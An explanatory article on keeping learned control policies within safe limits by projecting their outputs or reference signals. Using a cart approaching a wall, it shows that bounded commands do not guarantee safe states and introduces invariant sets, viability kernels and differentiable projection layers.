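# Keeping learned control policies inside safe sets by projecting outputs and reference signals

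## The setting: a learned policy, a tracking controller and a limit

A control policy is a rule that turns the measured condition of a machine into a command for it. Engineers long derived or tuned such rules by hand. Reinforcement learning produces them by trial and error, usually as a neural network that nobody can check line by line. Many of the machines have limits that their owners never want crossed. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) lists limits on the temperatures and pressures of a datacentre cooling plant, the angles and torques of a robot, and the distance between an autonomous vehicle and nearby obstacles.

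One common remedy leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small component after it. The component replaces any command outside a set of allowed commands with one inside it, often the nearest one (a projection). This is easy to build and guarantees that every command sent is in the allowed set, but the thing to protect is a physical state, such as a position or a temperature. The main question of the subject is how far the guarantee about commands extends to that state.

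### The control loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the system does next. For a cart on a straight track, the state includes velocity as well as position, since a parked cart and a speeding one can be in the same place. The policy's output is the signal it sends at each step, called an "action" in learning papers and an "input" in control papers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed-loop control law as a function u = π(x, t) from the current state x and the time t to the input u. Because the law uses the current state at every step, the command changes when wind or friction pushes the machine off course, whereas a schedule of commands fixed in advance would not adjust.

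Robots often have layered control loops. An upper layer picks where the robot should go, and a faster lower layer gets it there. In the quadrotor drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the trajectory planner runs at about 10 steps per second and the flight controller at about 200. The upper layer gives the lower layer a target value, called the reference or setpoint. The lower layer is the tracking controller, and the difference between the commanded value and the actual one is the tracking error. The PID controller, which is widely used in industry, adds three terms that are proportional to the tracking error, its accumulated value over time, and its rate of change, respectively.

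The actuators, such as motors, valves and brakes, are at the bottom of the stack. Each has a maximum force or flow, and a command above the maximum produces only the maximum. Because of this limit, which engineers call saturation, an actuator's output can be quite different from what the controller commanded.

### A cart and a wall

A single example is enough for most of the theory. A cart on a straight track has position p, velocity v and acceleration u, and the policy or a tracking controller sets the acceleration:

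dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

A wall stands just beyond p = 1, so the safe set, which is the set of states the system must not leave, contains all pairs (p, v) with p ≤ 1. The choice of units is arbitrary, and metres and seconds will do.

The cart's tracking controller is

u = −ω²(p − r) − 2ζωv,

where r is the reference. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the cart towards r, and the second like a damper that resists its motion. For a constant r, the tracking error e = r − p then obeys

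e″ + 2ζω e′ + ω² e = 0,

where each prime stands for one derivative in time. Gammelli and colleagues work through the same system with general gains, k_p on the position error and k_d on the velocity, and show that it is stable exactly when both gains are positive. Here k_p = ω² and k_d = 2ζω, so any positive ω and ζ will bring the cart to rest at r in the end. The number ω sets the speed of response: doubling it halves the time that the whole manoeuvre takes. The number ζ sets the damping. From a standing start, with ζ at 1 or above, the cart creeps up to r and never passes it. With ζ below 1 it swings past r and comes back.

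This holds only while the formula yields an acceleration the motor can deliver. For a cart at rest at p = 0 with reference r = 1, the formula initially gives u = ω². With ω = 1 this equals the motor's limit of 1, but with ω = 2 it is 4, and the motor still supplies only 1. While the motor is saturated, the equation for e does not describe the cart. The survey *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) opens with a nearly identical cart, which allows positions up to 1 but limits the input to 0.1. The cart's control law has a gain of 0.917 on the position error, so a jump of the reference from 0 to 0.5, well inside the position limit, produces a command of about 0.46.

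### What training optimises

Suppose now that a learned policy drives the cart. Its parameters θ are the weights of its network, which training adjusts in response to a reward.

The reward is a numerical score for each step. For a cart that should park close to the wall, it might be −|p − 0.95|, minus a further 100 if p exceeds 1.

The value function gives the expected total reward that a policy will collect from each state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A state can have a good immediate reward but a very low value. For example, a cart at p = 0.9 with velocity 1 gets a good reward at this step (−0.05), but its value is very low because it is about to hit the wall.

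The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected total most. Training repeatedly estimates this direction from recorded runs and moves θ a small step along it. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the update as θ_new = θ + α∇V, where V is the value and α is a small step size. Control engineers tend to describe the same process as lowering a cost, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020).

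The value function accounts for future penalties, so a large enough penalty will probably teach any policy to keep off the wall most of the time. There are several reasons why it won't do so every time.

Dalal and colleagues point out that a policy that starts out random cannot respect a limit early in training. Even with a carefully shaped reward, it must break the limit often enough for the penalty to affect the value estimates. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they can destroy a real cooling plant.

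Maximizing expected reward can favor a policy that occasionally fails. A policy that hits the wall for one step in one run out of 10,000, at a penalty of 100, loses 0.01 in expected reward, and arriving slightly sooner in the other 9,999 runs can make up for that. A larger penalty increases the gain needed to offset the collision, but the trade is still possible. Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the reward and sets a budget for safety costs, but the budget usually applies to the expected total cost. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object that such a budget still permits rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the budget as weaker than requiring the constraint to hold at every time step, and distinguishes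 it from a chance constraint, which requires the state to remain safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods that learn online still use the budget on expected total cost.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a correctly specified reward does not guarantee a safe policy, because trained policies do badly in states unlike those they were trained on. One could try to prove that a trained network never sends a dangerous output, but Gros and colleagues see limited opportunities to formally verify such policies.

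Penalties and budgets are still useful. Krasowski and colleagues say the main advantage of these methods is that they need no explicit model of the system, and recommend them where an unsafe action does no great damage. But a hard guarantee, one that covers every step of training and operation, requires a model that includes everything safety-relevant the real system might do.

### Two places for a limit

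A safety filter is a component outside the policy that automatically monitors the proposed actions and modifies them when necessary. Its main advantage is that the safety proof does not have to involve the neural network. If the filter passes only signals that are guaranteed to keep the cart off the wall, the proof holds for both trained and untrained policies, and it remains valid after retraining.

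Engineers in industry had an older reason to handle limits separately. Garone and colleagues describe an engineer whose controller works well for small signals but must now respect limits under large ones. The engineer could redesign the controller from scratch, but many prefer to keep it and add a part that handles the limits, because a good deal of work has already gone into its tuning, stability analysis and certification.

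Such a component can sit in either of two places:

- policy → **limit on the output** → actuators → cart
- policy → **limit on the reference** → tracking controller → actuators → cart

In the upper arrangement, the policy sends an acceleration, and the component changes it before it reaches the motor. In the lower one, the policy sends a destination as the reference, say r = 0.95. The component may change this reference, and the tracking controller then computes the acceleration from the resulting r and the current state. A reference governor is a component of this kind that uses the current state to determine how far the reference may move. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes it as a supervisor that restricts the reference given to a closed loop so that the predicted response meets the constraints. The method does not depend on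 where the reference comes from. In *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021), the reference comes from a human operator or the planner of an autonomous vehicle, and a learned policy can supply it instead.

A bound on u limits the push on the cart at each instant but leaves open where the cart will end up. Bounding r instead limits where the cart eventually comes to rest, but not how fast it travels on the way, how far it overshoots, or how much force the tracking controller commands. So although r ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 are both sensible rules for the cart, neither guarantees p ≤ 1.

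### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When somebody says that a projected policy is safe, the statement may mean any of the following:

1. **The signal is permitted now.** The output satisfies −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, or the reference satisfies r ≤ 1.
2. **The state is safe now.** The cart is at p ≤ 1.
3. **The state stays safe from now on.** The cart is at p ≤ 1 at this moment and at every later one.

Projection ensures by construction that the control signal is permitted, and a position sensor can confirm that the state is safe now. The cart's owner wants the state to stay safe, which these two conditions together do not guarantee. If the cart is at p = 0.9 with velocity 1 and the output is u = −1 (full braking), the output is permitted and the cart is short of the wall. But the cart needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so without the wall it would come to rest at p = 1.4. Changing the reference does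 not help, because the brakes deliver a deceleration of at most 1, even though the formula may give a far stronger one with r = 0 than with r = 1.

Whether the state stays safe also depends on which component chooses the later outputs. At p = 0.5 and velocity 0.8, the cart can still stop at p = 0.82 if it starts braking at once. If the policy lets it coast, it reaches the limit in 0.625 units of time. The owner therefore needs both a state from which a safe continuation exists and a component that forces the system onto such a continuation in time, whatever the policy outputs.

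Gros and colleagues make the same distinction in their notation. They write the constraint as h(x, u) ≤ 0, and satisfying it at step k makes the system safe at step k. They write S(x) for a set of inputs, which may change with the state, such that keeping the input in S(x) at every step guarantees the constraint at all later times. Projecting onto S(x) therefore gives lasting safety, but S(x) must be found first, which they say can be prohibitively difficult in general. The "safe set" in their title is this set of inputs, not a set of states. The phrase is used for both, which is one reason readers confuse the two claims.

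### Origins

Control engineers first met this problem as actuator saturation, and Kapasouris, Athans and Stein worked on feedback design for saturating actuators in the late 1980s. According to Garone and colleagues, the same three introduced the first reference governor, in continuous time, in a 1990 paper. Gilbert, Kolmanovsky and Tan followed with the discrete-time version in 1994 and 1995. In deep reinforcement learning, Pham and colleagues added an optimisation step after a robot arm's policy in 2017, using constraints that experts had written by hand. In January 2018, Dalal and colleagues followed with a "safety layer" that projects each action using a linear model learned from data. In their simulations, they set the limit slightly inside the true boundary to leave room for evasive action despite inertia.

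## Clipping and projection onto a fixed set

Suppose that the permitted signals form a fixed set C, the same in every state. For the cart, C could be the accelerations from −1 to 1, or the references r ≤ 1. The geometry is the same for outputs and references, so let w = π(x) be whatever signal the policy proposes in state x. Projection replaces w by the point of C closest to it:

P(w) = the u in C that minimises ½‖u − w‖²,

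where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The factor ½ makes no difference to the answer and is there to tidy the derivative, which becomes u − w. If w is already in C, the closest point is w itself and nothing changes. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define their safety filter this way, and they assume that the permitted set is convex so that the answer is a single point.

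### Why there is exactly one closest point

A set is closed if it contains its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If a set is not closed, it may have no point closest to a given proposal. For example, if the cart's acceleration had to be strictly below 1, no allowed value would be closest to a proposal of 1.5, because 0.999 is closer than 0.99, 0.9999 is closer still, and so on.

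Convexity rules out ties. Suppose two different points a and b of C were both at the smallest distance d from w. Their midpoint m also belongs to C, and a line of algebra gives

‖m − w‖² = d² − ¼‖a − b‖².

So m would be closer than the two closest points, which is impossible.

Projection onto a closed convex set also never increases the distance between two signals. Let p = P(w), and let z be any other point of C. The angle at p between the direction to w and the direction to z is at least 90 degrees, that is,

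(w − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0,

because otherwise a short step from p towards z would stay in C and come closer to w. Now take two proposals w₁ and w₂ with projections p₁ and p₂. Writing this inequality once for each, with the other projection as z, and adding the two gives

‖p₂ − p₁‖² ≤ (w₂ − w₁)·(p₂ − p₁),

and hence ‖p₂ − p₁‖ ≤ ‖w₂ − w₁‖. If sensor noise shifts the policy's proposal by 0.01, the projected command shifts by at most 0.01. And since a permitted signal is its own projection, the inequality also means that projecting w cannot take it further from any permitted signal, including the best one for the task.

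Both properties fail for non-convex sets. Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead, and its permitted steering commands are −1 to −0.3 and 0.3 to 1. A proposed command of 0 has two closest permitted commands, −0.3 and 0.3. A proposal of 0.01 is projected to 0.3 and one of −0.01 to −0.3, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.6. A noisy signal near zero could therefore make the car twitch between left and right.

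*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles a non-convex set that is a union of convex pieces with flat sides. A second neural network estimates the distance from the proposal to each non-empty piece, and the method projects onto the piece with the smallest estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the result may be further from the proposal than necessary, but it is still permitted. The result can still jump when the selected piece changes.

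### Formulas for common sets

For a box, where each component has its own bounds lᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ hᵢ, projection is the same thing as clipping:

P(w)ᵢ = min(max(wᵢ, lᵢ), hᵢ).

The squared distance is a sum with one term per component, and the bounds don't link the components, so each term can be minimised separately.

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, a·u ≤ b. Here

P(w) = w − max(0, (a·w − b)/‖a‖²) a.

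The formula measures how far w oversteps the limit and moves it straight back along a, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Several such limits together define a polyhedron, or a polytope if the region is bounded. There is no general formula for it, and the projection becomes a quadratic program:

minimise ½‖u − w‖² subject to Au ≤ b,

with one row of A and one entry of b per limit. The work lies in finding out which limits hold with equality at the closest point. Once those are known, only a set of linear equations remains.

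Which safe point is closest also depends on the units. Suppose two pumps share a power supply, so that u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the policy proposes (1, 1). Projection gives (0.5, 0.5). If an engineer expresses the second pump's power in units half as large, its numbers double and its squared error counts four times as much. The projection, converted back to the old units, becomes (0.2, 0.8). Clipping to a box doesn't have this problem, because rescaling one component doesn't change how the others are clipped.

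### Clipping first gives a different answer

In the two-pump example, each pump now also has a range from 0 to 1. The permitted set is then the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The policy proposes (1.5, 0.5).

*Direct projection.* The total is 2, which exceeds the shared limit by 1. The half-space formula subtracts 0.5 from each component and gives (1, 0). This point is also within the individual ranges, so it is the point in the triangle closest to the proposal, at a distance of 0.71.

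Clipping first gives (1, 0.5). The total is still 0.5 too high, so projection then subtracts 0.25 from each coordinate. The result is (0.75, 0.25), which is 0.79 from the original point.

Both results are permitted, but the plant runs differently under each, and only the one computed directly is the projection of the policy's original output. Clipping first discards the information that this output was 1.5 for the first pump rather than 1.

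The opposite order, projecting and then clipping, can be worse. For three pumps under the same kind of limits, consider the proposal (0.9, 0.9, −0.8). Its total is 1, so projection onto the shared limit leaves it unchanged. Clipping then raises the last component to 0, which brings the total to 1.8 and violates the shared limit. Projecting onto all the limits at once gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). A designer who applies several limits one after another therefore has to check that the final result satisfies all of them.

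### Other ways into the set

Projection is one of several ways to produce a permitted signal. It returns the closest one, which isn't always the one a designer would want. In the example above, the policy's output for the first pump was three times its output for the second, and projection switched the second pump off.

**Squashing** passes each raw component z through a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh, whose values lie strictly between −1 and 1. It changes even values already within the bounds, so a raw 0.5 becomes 0.46, while a raw 1.5 becomes 0.91. Squashing is smooth and takes little compute, but it bounds each component separately, so it can't enforce a limit on a sum of components.

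**Scaling** moves the proposal in a straight line towards an anchor point u₀ inside the set until it reaches the set. With the anchor (0.25, 0.25), the pumps' proposal (1.5, 0.5) moves to about (0.67, 0.33). If the signal is a robot's velocity and the anchor is zero, scaling slows the robot without changing its heading.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, describe a soft version. Let q(w) be the result of ordinary scaling, or w itself if w is permitted. Their layer outputs

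u₀ + r(‖w − u₀‖²)(q(w) − u₀),

where r rises smoothly towards 1 but never gets there. Two different proposals now always give two different results, which helps training. The price is that the boundary is out of reach. A cart with this layer could never brake at exactly −1, and the same goes for tanh. The shortfall shrinks as the raw output grows, and Schneider and Kuhn bound the resulting loss in performance when something limits the size of the raw output.

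**Masking** prevents the policy from choosing a forbidden signal. Suppose a policy makes a cart brake, coast or accelerate with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If accelerating is forbidden, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.4 and 0.6. For continuous signals, Krasowski and colleagues propose a linear map that shrinks the full box of outputs onto a smaller permitted box with the same centre. Masking needs a good description of the permitted set before the policy acts. If only a few permitted outputs are known, the policy has little to choose from and cannot learn properly.

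**Replacement** tests the proposed output and, if it fails, sends a different one. The substitute can be a random permitted output or the output of a fallback controller, such as full braking. The fallback requires only a test and one known safe output. Krasowski and colleagues note that it is the only feasible option when computing the whole permitted set takes too long.

The operations also affect a random policy differently. Suppose the cart's policy draws its raw acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. About 34% of the draws exceed the limit of 1, and almost none fall below −1.

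| Operation | Direction of a forbidden signal | Distribution of the cart's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Changes in general, since the signal takes the shortest way into the set | 34% are exactly 1; the others are unchanged |
| Squashing with tanh | Changes, since each component shrinks by its own factor | A smooth curve; none at 1, about 9% above 0.9 |
| Scaling, ordinary | Preserved as seen from the anchor | Same as projection in one dimension |
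| Scaling, soft | Preserved as seen from the anchor | Spread over the interior, none at the limits |
| Masking by redrawing | No forbidden signal arises | Inside the limits, every value becomes 1.53 times as likely |
| Masking by a linear map | Preserved from the centre if all sides shrink equally | Same shape, but narrower |
| Replacement by full braking | Lost | 34% are exactly −1 |
| Replacement by a random output | Lost | 34% are spread evenly from −1 to 1 |

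In more than one dimension, projection and ordinary scaling move the probability of forbidden signals to different parts of the boundary. Projection sends all forbidden signals on a line perpendicular to a flat side to the same point, while scaling sends all forbidden signals on a ray from the anchor to the same point. Krasowski and colleagues observe that a projected policy therefore tries boundary outputs disproportionately often during training.

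### Projection as a layer of the network

An engineer can add projection after training, as a separate program between the policy and the machine, or make it the last layer of the network, so that training takes it into account. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) favour the second option in *Πnet*, because a network trained without limits may perform poorly or become unstable in training. If the training objective is linear, for instance, the unconstrained network can push its output towards infinity.

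Training requires the derivative of the layer, which describes how P(w) changes when w changes slightly. Inside the set, P(w) = w, so every change passes through. Where w is beyond a flat side, changes parallel to the side pass through but changes perpendicular to it have no effect, so projection loses that part of the gradient. The derivative doesn't exist on the dividing lines between these regions, but the lines take up no area, so for most purposes this doesn't matter. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) provides a substitute, the HS-Jacobian, which is defined on these lines too and takes little computation.

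For a box or half-space, the derivative of P(w) follows from its formula. A polytope is harder because a solver may take hundreds of steps to compute P(w). Unrolling records every step and differentiates through it, which uses considerable memory. Implicit differentiation instead differentiates a known set of equations that the solution satisfies regardless of the solver's steps. This gives a linear system whose solution is the derivative.

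*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) used implicit differentiation to make a quadratic program into a network layer. Its solver handles many programs at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and once a program is solved, finding the derivative takes almost no extra computation. In 2019 Agrawal, Amos and colleagues extended the idea to a broad class of convex problems, and their software, cvxpylayers, became a common tool for building projections into policies.

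These general tools are slow for large problems. Πnet is faster because it handles only projections. It first splits the limits into parts that are easy to project onto. For the two pumps, it would introduce an extra variable s for the total. The conditions then split into a plane, s = u₁ + u₂, and a box, with u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 and s at most 1. There is a formula for projecting onto each. Πnet alternates between the two using Douglas–Rachford splitting, which carries a running correction from one round to the next. Clipping and projecting in turn without this correction can end at the wrong point, as the three pumps show. To compute the derivative, Πnet applies implicit differentiation to the point where the rounds converge.

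Grontas and colleagues tested the Πnet layer on problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. On a CPU, Πnet solved 1,024 problems in 0.096 seconds, while cvxpylayers took 2.6 seconds. The average constraint violation was at most 0.00005 for both. On problems ten times as large, with a non-convex objective, Πnet took about 6 milliseconds per problem on a GPU. A conventional solver took about 10 seconds, although its answers are more exact. Grontas and colleagues accept a solution as optimal if it violates no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value is within 5% of the best.

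On the smaller problems, Πnet was 27 times as fast as cvxpylayers on the batch but only 2.3 times as fast on a single problem. Most of its advantage there comes from solving many problems at once, which matters in training. A controller in operation needs only one projection per step. On a single convex problem of the smaller size, the conventional solver OSQP took 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds, and Πnet took 5.5. A quadrotor's flight controller running at 200 steps per second has 5 milliseconds for all the computation in each step. Its output has only a few components, so either method would probably be fast enough, but there is little reason to prefer Πnet over OSQP there.

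*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) starts at the network's proposal and reduces the sum of the squared constraint violations step by step until it is nearly zero. This finds a permitted point near the proposal, though usually not the closest. For the pumps' proposal (1.5, 0.5), plain gradient descent in very small steps would stop at about (0.93, 0.07), whereas the projection is (1, 0). An extra term in the training loss penalises the distance between the proposal and the corrected output, so that the network learns to make proposals that need smaller corrections.

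Nguyen and Donti compared FSNet with exact projection on 2,000 quadratic programs of 100 variables. When the problems were solved in batches, FSNet took 0.12 seconds in total and the projection took 13.7. When they were solved one at a time, FSNet took 180 seconds, the projection 225 and a conventional solver 140. FSNet's violations of the equations averaged 0.00013 per problem and reached 0.0008, while those of the exact projection were around 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. Nguyen and Donti's proof that the descent reaches a permitted point assumes that the violation function has no flat spots away from its minimum. The usual convex limits tend to satisfy this assumption, but non-convex ones may not.

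Recent variants include *ProjNet*, from *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which projects onto the permitted set and then adds layers that move the result within it. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists five more from 2026, including layers for constraints on matrices and for networks that model physical laws.

### What holds after the projection

When the projection has a closed formula, as for a box or a half-space, the component's output is in C, apart from rounding. An iterative solver gets the output into C only up to a tolerance, so small violations can still occur. Chung and Kousik raise this objection to iterative layers for general nonlinear limits. Πnet has a milder version of the problem. After a finite number of rounds, its output satisfies the equations exactly but may violate the inequalities slightly, by an amount that shrinks with more rounds. If the pumps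 must never draw more than 1 unit in total and the solver is accurate to 0.001, the engineer can allow for the error by projecting onto u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.999. The solver must also finish in time, and the component needs a permitted signal to send if it doesn't.

The guarantee covers only the signal at this step. P(w) depends on the proposal and the set C, not on the cart's position or velocity. A proposed acceleration of 1.5 therefore becomes 1 whether the cart is a hundred metres from the wall or a centimetre away and moving towards it.

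## Why permitted outputs can still lead to a forbidden state

The argument is short:

1. The component keeps every output within a fixed bound.
2. The state accumulates the effects of successive outputs.
3. A sum of bounded terms can grow without limit as the number of terms grows.
4. So a bound on the outputs does not, in general, bound the state.

The unstated assumption here is that the effects of past outputs do not fade. They do fade in a room that loses heat through its walls, so limiting the heater's power also limits the temperature. In many machines, they don't fade, or don't fade fast enough.

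Suppose a tank with a capacity of 10 units contains 4 units of water, and a drain removes 0.4 units a minute. A policy sets the inflow, which a component clips to at most 1 unit a minute. If the policy keeps outputting 1 or more, the level rises by 0.6 units a minute. The tank is full after 10 minutes and then overflows, although every inflow was permitted. Even at a level of 9.99, reducing the inflow to 0.4 or less would have prevented the overflow, but the fixed bound still permits an inflow of 1.

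The cart is at p = 0 with velocity 2, and the limit is 1 away. Full braking stops the cart after 2 units of time. Its average velocity during that time is 1, so it needs a distance of 2. In general, the stopping distance is v²/2. Even under full braking, the cart crosses the limit after 0.59 units of time, still moving at 1.41. No permitted output can prevent this by then, so the cart's speed had to be limited earlier.

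Suppose an unstable system follows dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the safe set |x| ≤ 2. A falling pole behaves roughly like this, since the further it leans, the faster it falls. At x = 1.5, even the strongest correction, u = −1, leaves dx/dt = 0.5, and x reaches 2 after 0.69 units of time. Enlarging the safe set to |x| ≤ 100 would only delay the failure to 5.3 units of time.

### Invariant sets

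A set K of states is *forward invariant* under a given control law if every trajectory that starts in K stays in K at all later times. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this is a property of the system and its controller together. K is *control invariant* if some permitted control law makes it forward invariant.

The tank's levels from 0 to 10 form a control invariant set, because an inflow of 0.4 holds the level wherever it is. The set is not forward invariant under a policy that always outputs an inflow of 1. For the unstable system, the safe set |x| ≤ 2 is not control invariant, but the smaller set |x| ≤ 1 is, because the control law u = −x is permitted there and holds every state in place.

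The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, so each safe set has a largest control invariant subset, which mathematicians call the viability kernel. From any safe state outside it, the system leaves the safe set in finite time, whatever the controller does. In robotics papers, these states are called "inevitable collision states". Hobbs and colleagues call the invariant subset the "safe set" and the larger set that the designer specified the "constraint set".

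For the cart, the kernel follows from the stopping distance. A cart that moves towards the limit can stay safe exactly if

p + v²/2 ≤ 1,

and one that is at rest or moving away needs only p ≤ 1. At position p, the highest speed from which it can still stop is therefore √(2(1 − p)). Hobbs and colleagues derive the same set for a spacecraft approaching an object. It can be much smaller than the safe set. Of all the cart's states with positions from 0 to 1 and velocities from 0 to 4, every one is in the safe set, but only 24% are in the kernel.

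### A test at the boundary

A trajectory can't jump, so it can leave K only by crossing the boundary. It is therefore enough to check the boundary instead of every trajectory from every state of K, which would be impossible. K is forward invariant if and only if, at every point of its boundary, the state's velocity points into K or along the boundary. Mitio Nagumo gave this condition in a 1942 paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

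To write this in symbols, let h be a function that is zero on the boundary of K, positive inside and negative outside. If the system and its controller together follow dx/dt = f(x), the condition is

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions for this form of the theorem. The function h must be smooth, and its gradient must be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. The function f must be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x.

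A small example shows why these conditions matter. Let K be the set x ≤ 0 and let dx/dt = 1, so the state leaves K. With h = −x, the left-hand side is −1 and the test correctly fails. The function h = −x³ describes the same set, but its gradient is zero at x = 0, so the test passes even though the state leaves K.

Now let dx/dt = 2√|x|, which is not Lipschitz at 0. The velocity at the boundary is zero, so the test passes with h = −x. One solution stays at x = 0 forever, but another, x = t², starts at the same point and leaves K. Nagumo proved that for a closed set and a continuous f, his tangency condition guarantees that at least one solution stays in the set. In a separate theorem, he guaranteed that every solution stays by also assuming a Lipschitz-type bound, which compares f at a point outside K with f at the closest point of K. A filter that switches abruptly between two outputs makes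 f discontinuous, so its designer can't apply these theorems directly.

For a control invariant set, some permitted output must pass the test at each boundary point. If we describe the cart's safe set by h = 1 − p, then h changes at the rate −v, which doesn't depend on the output u, so every output fails at p = 1 with positive velocity. With h = 1 − p − v²/2 and v > 0, the rate is −v(1 + u), which is zero for full braking and negative for anything weaker. Full braking is therefore the only output that passes on the edge of the kernel, and it takes the cart along the edge until it stops at p = 1.

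### The outputs that keep the state in the set

A digital controller acts in steps. Write F(x, u) for the state one step after the controller sends u in state x, and U for the fixed set of permitted outputs. Given a control invariant set K inside the safe set, the admissible output set in state x is

U_K(x) = {u in U such that F(x, u) is in K}.

In discrete time, K is control invariant exactly when, for every x in K, the set of outputs in U that keep the next state in K is non-empty. If U and K are closed and F is continuous, projection onto this set then has a solution whenever the state is in K, whatever output the policy proposes. The projected output takes the system to another state in K, so the projection also has a solution at every later step. This is one way to build the set S(x) that Gros and colleagues take as given.

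If K is the viability kernel, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) states that a safe policy must always choose outputs that keep the state in the kernel. No permitted output leads into the kernel from a safe state outside it. Otherwise, adding that state to the kernel would give a larger control invariant set, but the kernel is by definition the largest. The projection problem therefore has no solution from such a state.

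The cart shows how the admissible set shrinks. Suppose its controller holds the acceleration constant for steps of length T = 0.1, and let s = p + v²/2, the point where full braking would stop it. In one step the cart travels d = vT + uT²/2, and a line of algebra shows that s increases by (1 + u)d. As long as the cart is still moving towards the limit at the end of the step, u is admissible exactly if

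(1 + u)d ≤ 1 − s.

At p = 0.5, with a policy that proposes full acceleration (u = 1), this gives:

| Velocity | Stopping point s | Admissible outputs | Output after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.905 | −1 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.951 | −1 to −0.47 | −0.47 |
| 1.00 | 1 | −1 only | −1 |
| 1.10 | 1.105 | none | no solution |

A designer who doesn't know the kernel might require only that the next position satisfy p ≤ 1. Suppose a policy lets the cart coast at velocity 1 from p = 0.5. Coasting satisfies this rule at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, since the next position after 0.9 is exactly 1. At p = 1, every permitted output leads to a position between 1.095 and 1.105, so the projection has no solution. The violation became unavoidable when the policy coasted at p = 0.5, five steps earlier. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) states more generally that a constraint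 to avoid failure at each step can eventually become infeasible.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that accounts for this delay. The program, ReachECO, works with controllers that assign one fixed output to each of finitely many cells of the state space. It computes which regions the system can reach and, when it finds a possible failure, searches for a different output that avoids the failure. If no output does, the program goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation from there, which must be one step longer. It also checks the path between steps, because the system can leave the safe set and return before the next measurement.

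When the projection has no solution, the filter can fall back on full braking, which doesn't prevent the cart's collision but makes it slower.

### Computing an invariant set

We found the cart's kernel with school physics. For most systems there is no such formula, and a program has to find the set.

One method starts with the whole safe set, K₀, and repeatedly removes the states from which no permitted output leads back into what is left:

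Kᵢ₊₁ = {x in Kᵢ such that F(x, u) is in Kᵢ for some u in U}.

If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the largest control invariant subset of the starting set. Suppose the controller of the unstable system holds u constant for ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time, so that the next state is 2x + u. Starting from |x| ≤ 2, the first round leaves |x| ≤ 1.5, the second |x| ≤ 1.25 and the third |x| ≤ 1.125. The bound approaches 1 but never reaches it. A program that stops early therefore returns a set that is slightly too large, containing states from which no sequence of permitted outputs can keep the system within |x| ≤ 2.

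The iteration can also start from a small control invariant set, such as the single state x = 0, and add the states from which a permitted output leads into the current set. The bounds are then 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Each of these sets is control invariant, so the program can stop at any time with a usable answer. *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (Fiacchini and Alamir, 2018) describes both versions and explains why each round comes to require a lot of computation even for linear systems.

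If the system is linear and its limits are flat-sided, every set in the iteration from outside is a polytope. In each round, the program forms the polytope of all pairs (x, u) that satisfy the conditions, then eliminates u to get the polytope's shadow on the space of states. (This shadow is also called a projection, but computing it doesn't involve finding a closest point.) With a standard toolbox, Fiacchini and Alamir needed more than 40 seconds to compute the shadow of a random 10-dimensional polytope in 5 dimensions, and more than 15 minutes to go from 12 dimensions to 6. Listing the corners instead of the sides doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a box in 20 dimensions has 40 sides but about a million corners.

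Their own method does neither. It starts with a simple candidate, such as a box around the origin, and uses a linear program to test whether permitted outputs can bring every state in the box back into it after exactly N steps. If they can, the states from which the system can reach the box within N steps generate a control invariant set, which the linear program doesn't need in explicit form. Fiacchini and Alamir applied this to a system with 30 states and 15 inputs. In an earlier version, *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (Fiacchini and Alamir, 2017), a system with 20 states took less than two seconds. So the computation can stay manageable as the number of states grows, at least for linear systems and when an approximation is enough. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it can reject a candidate that would have worked.

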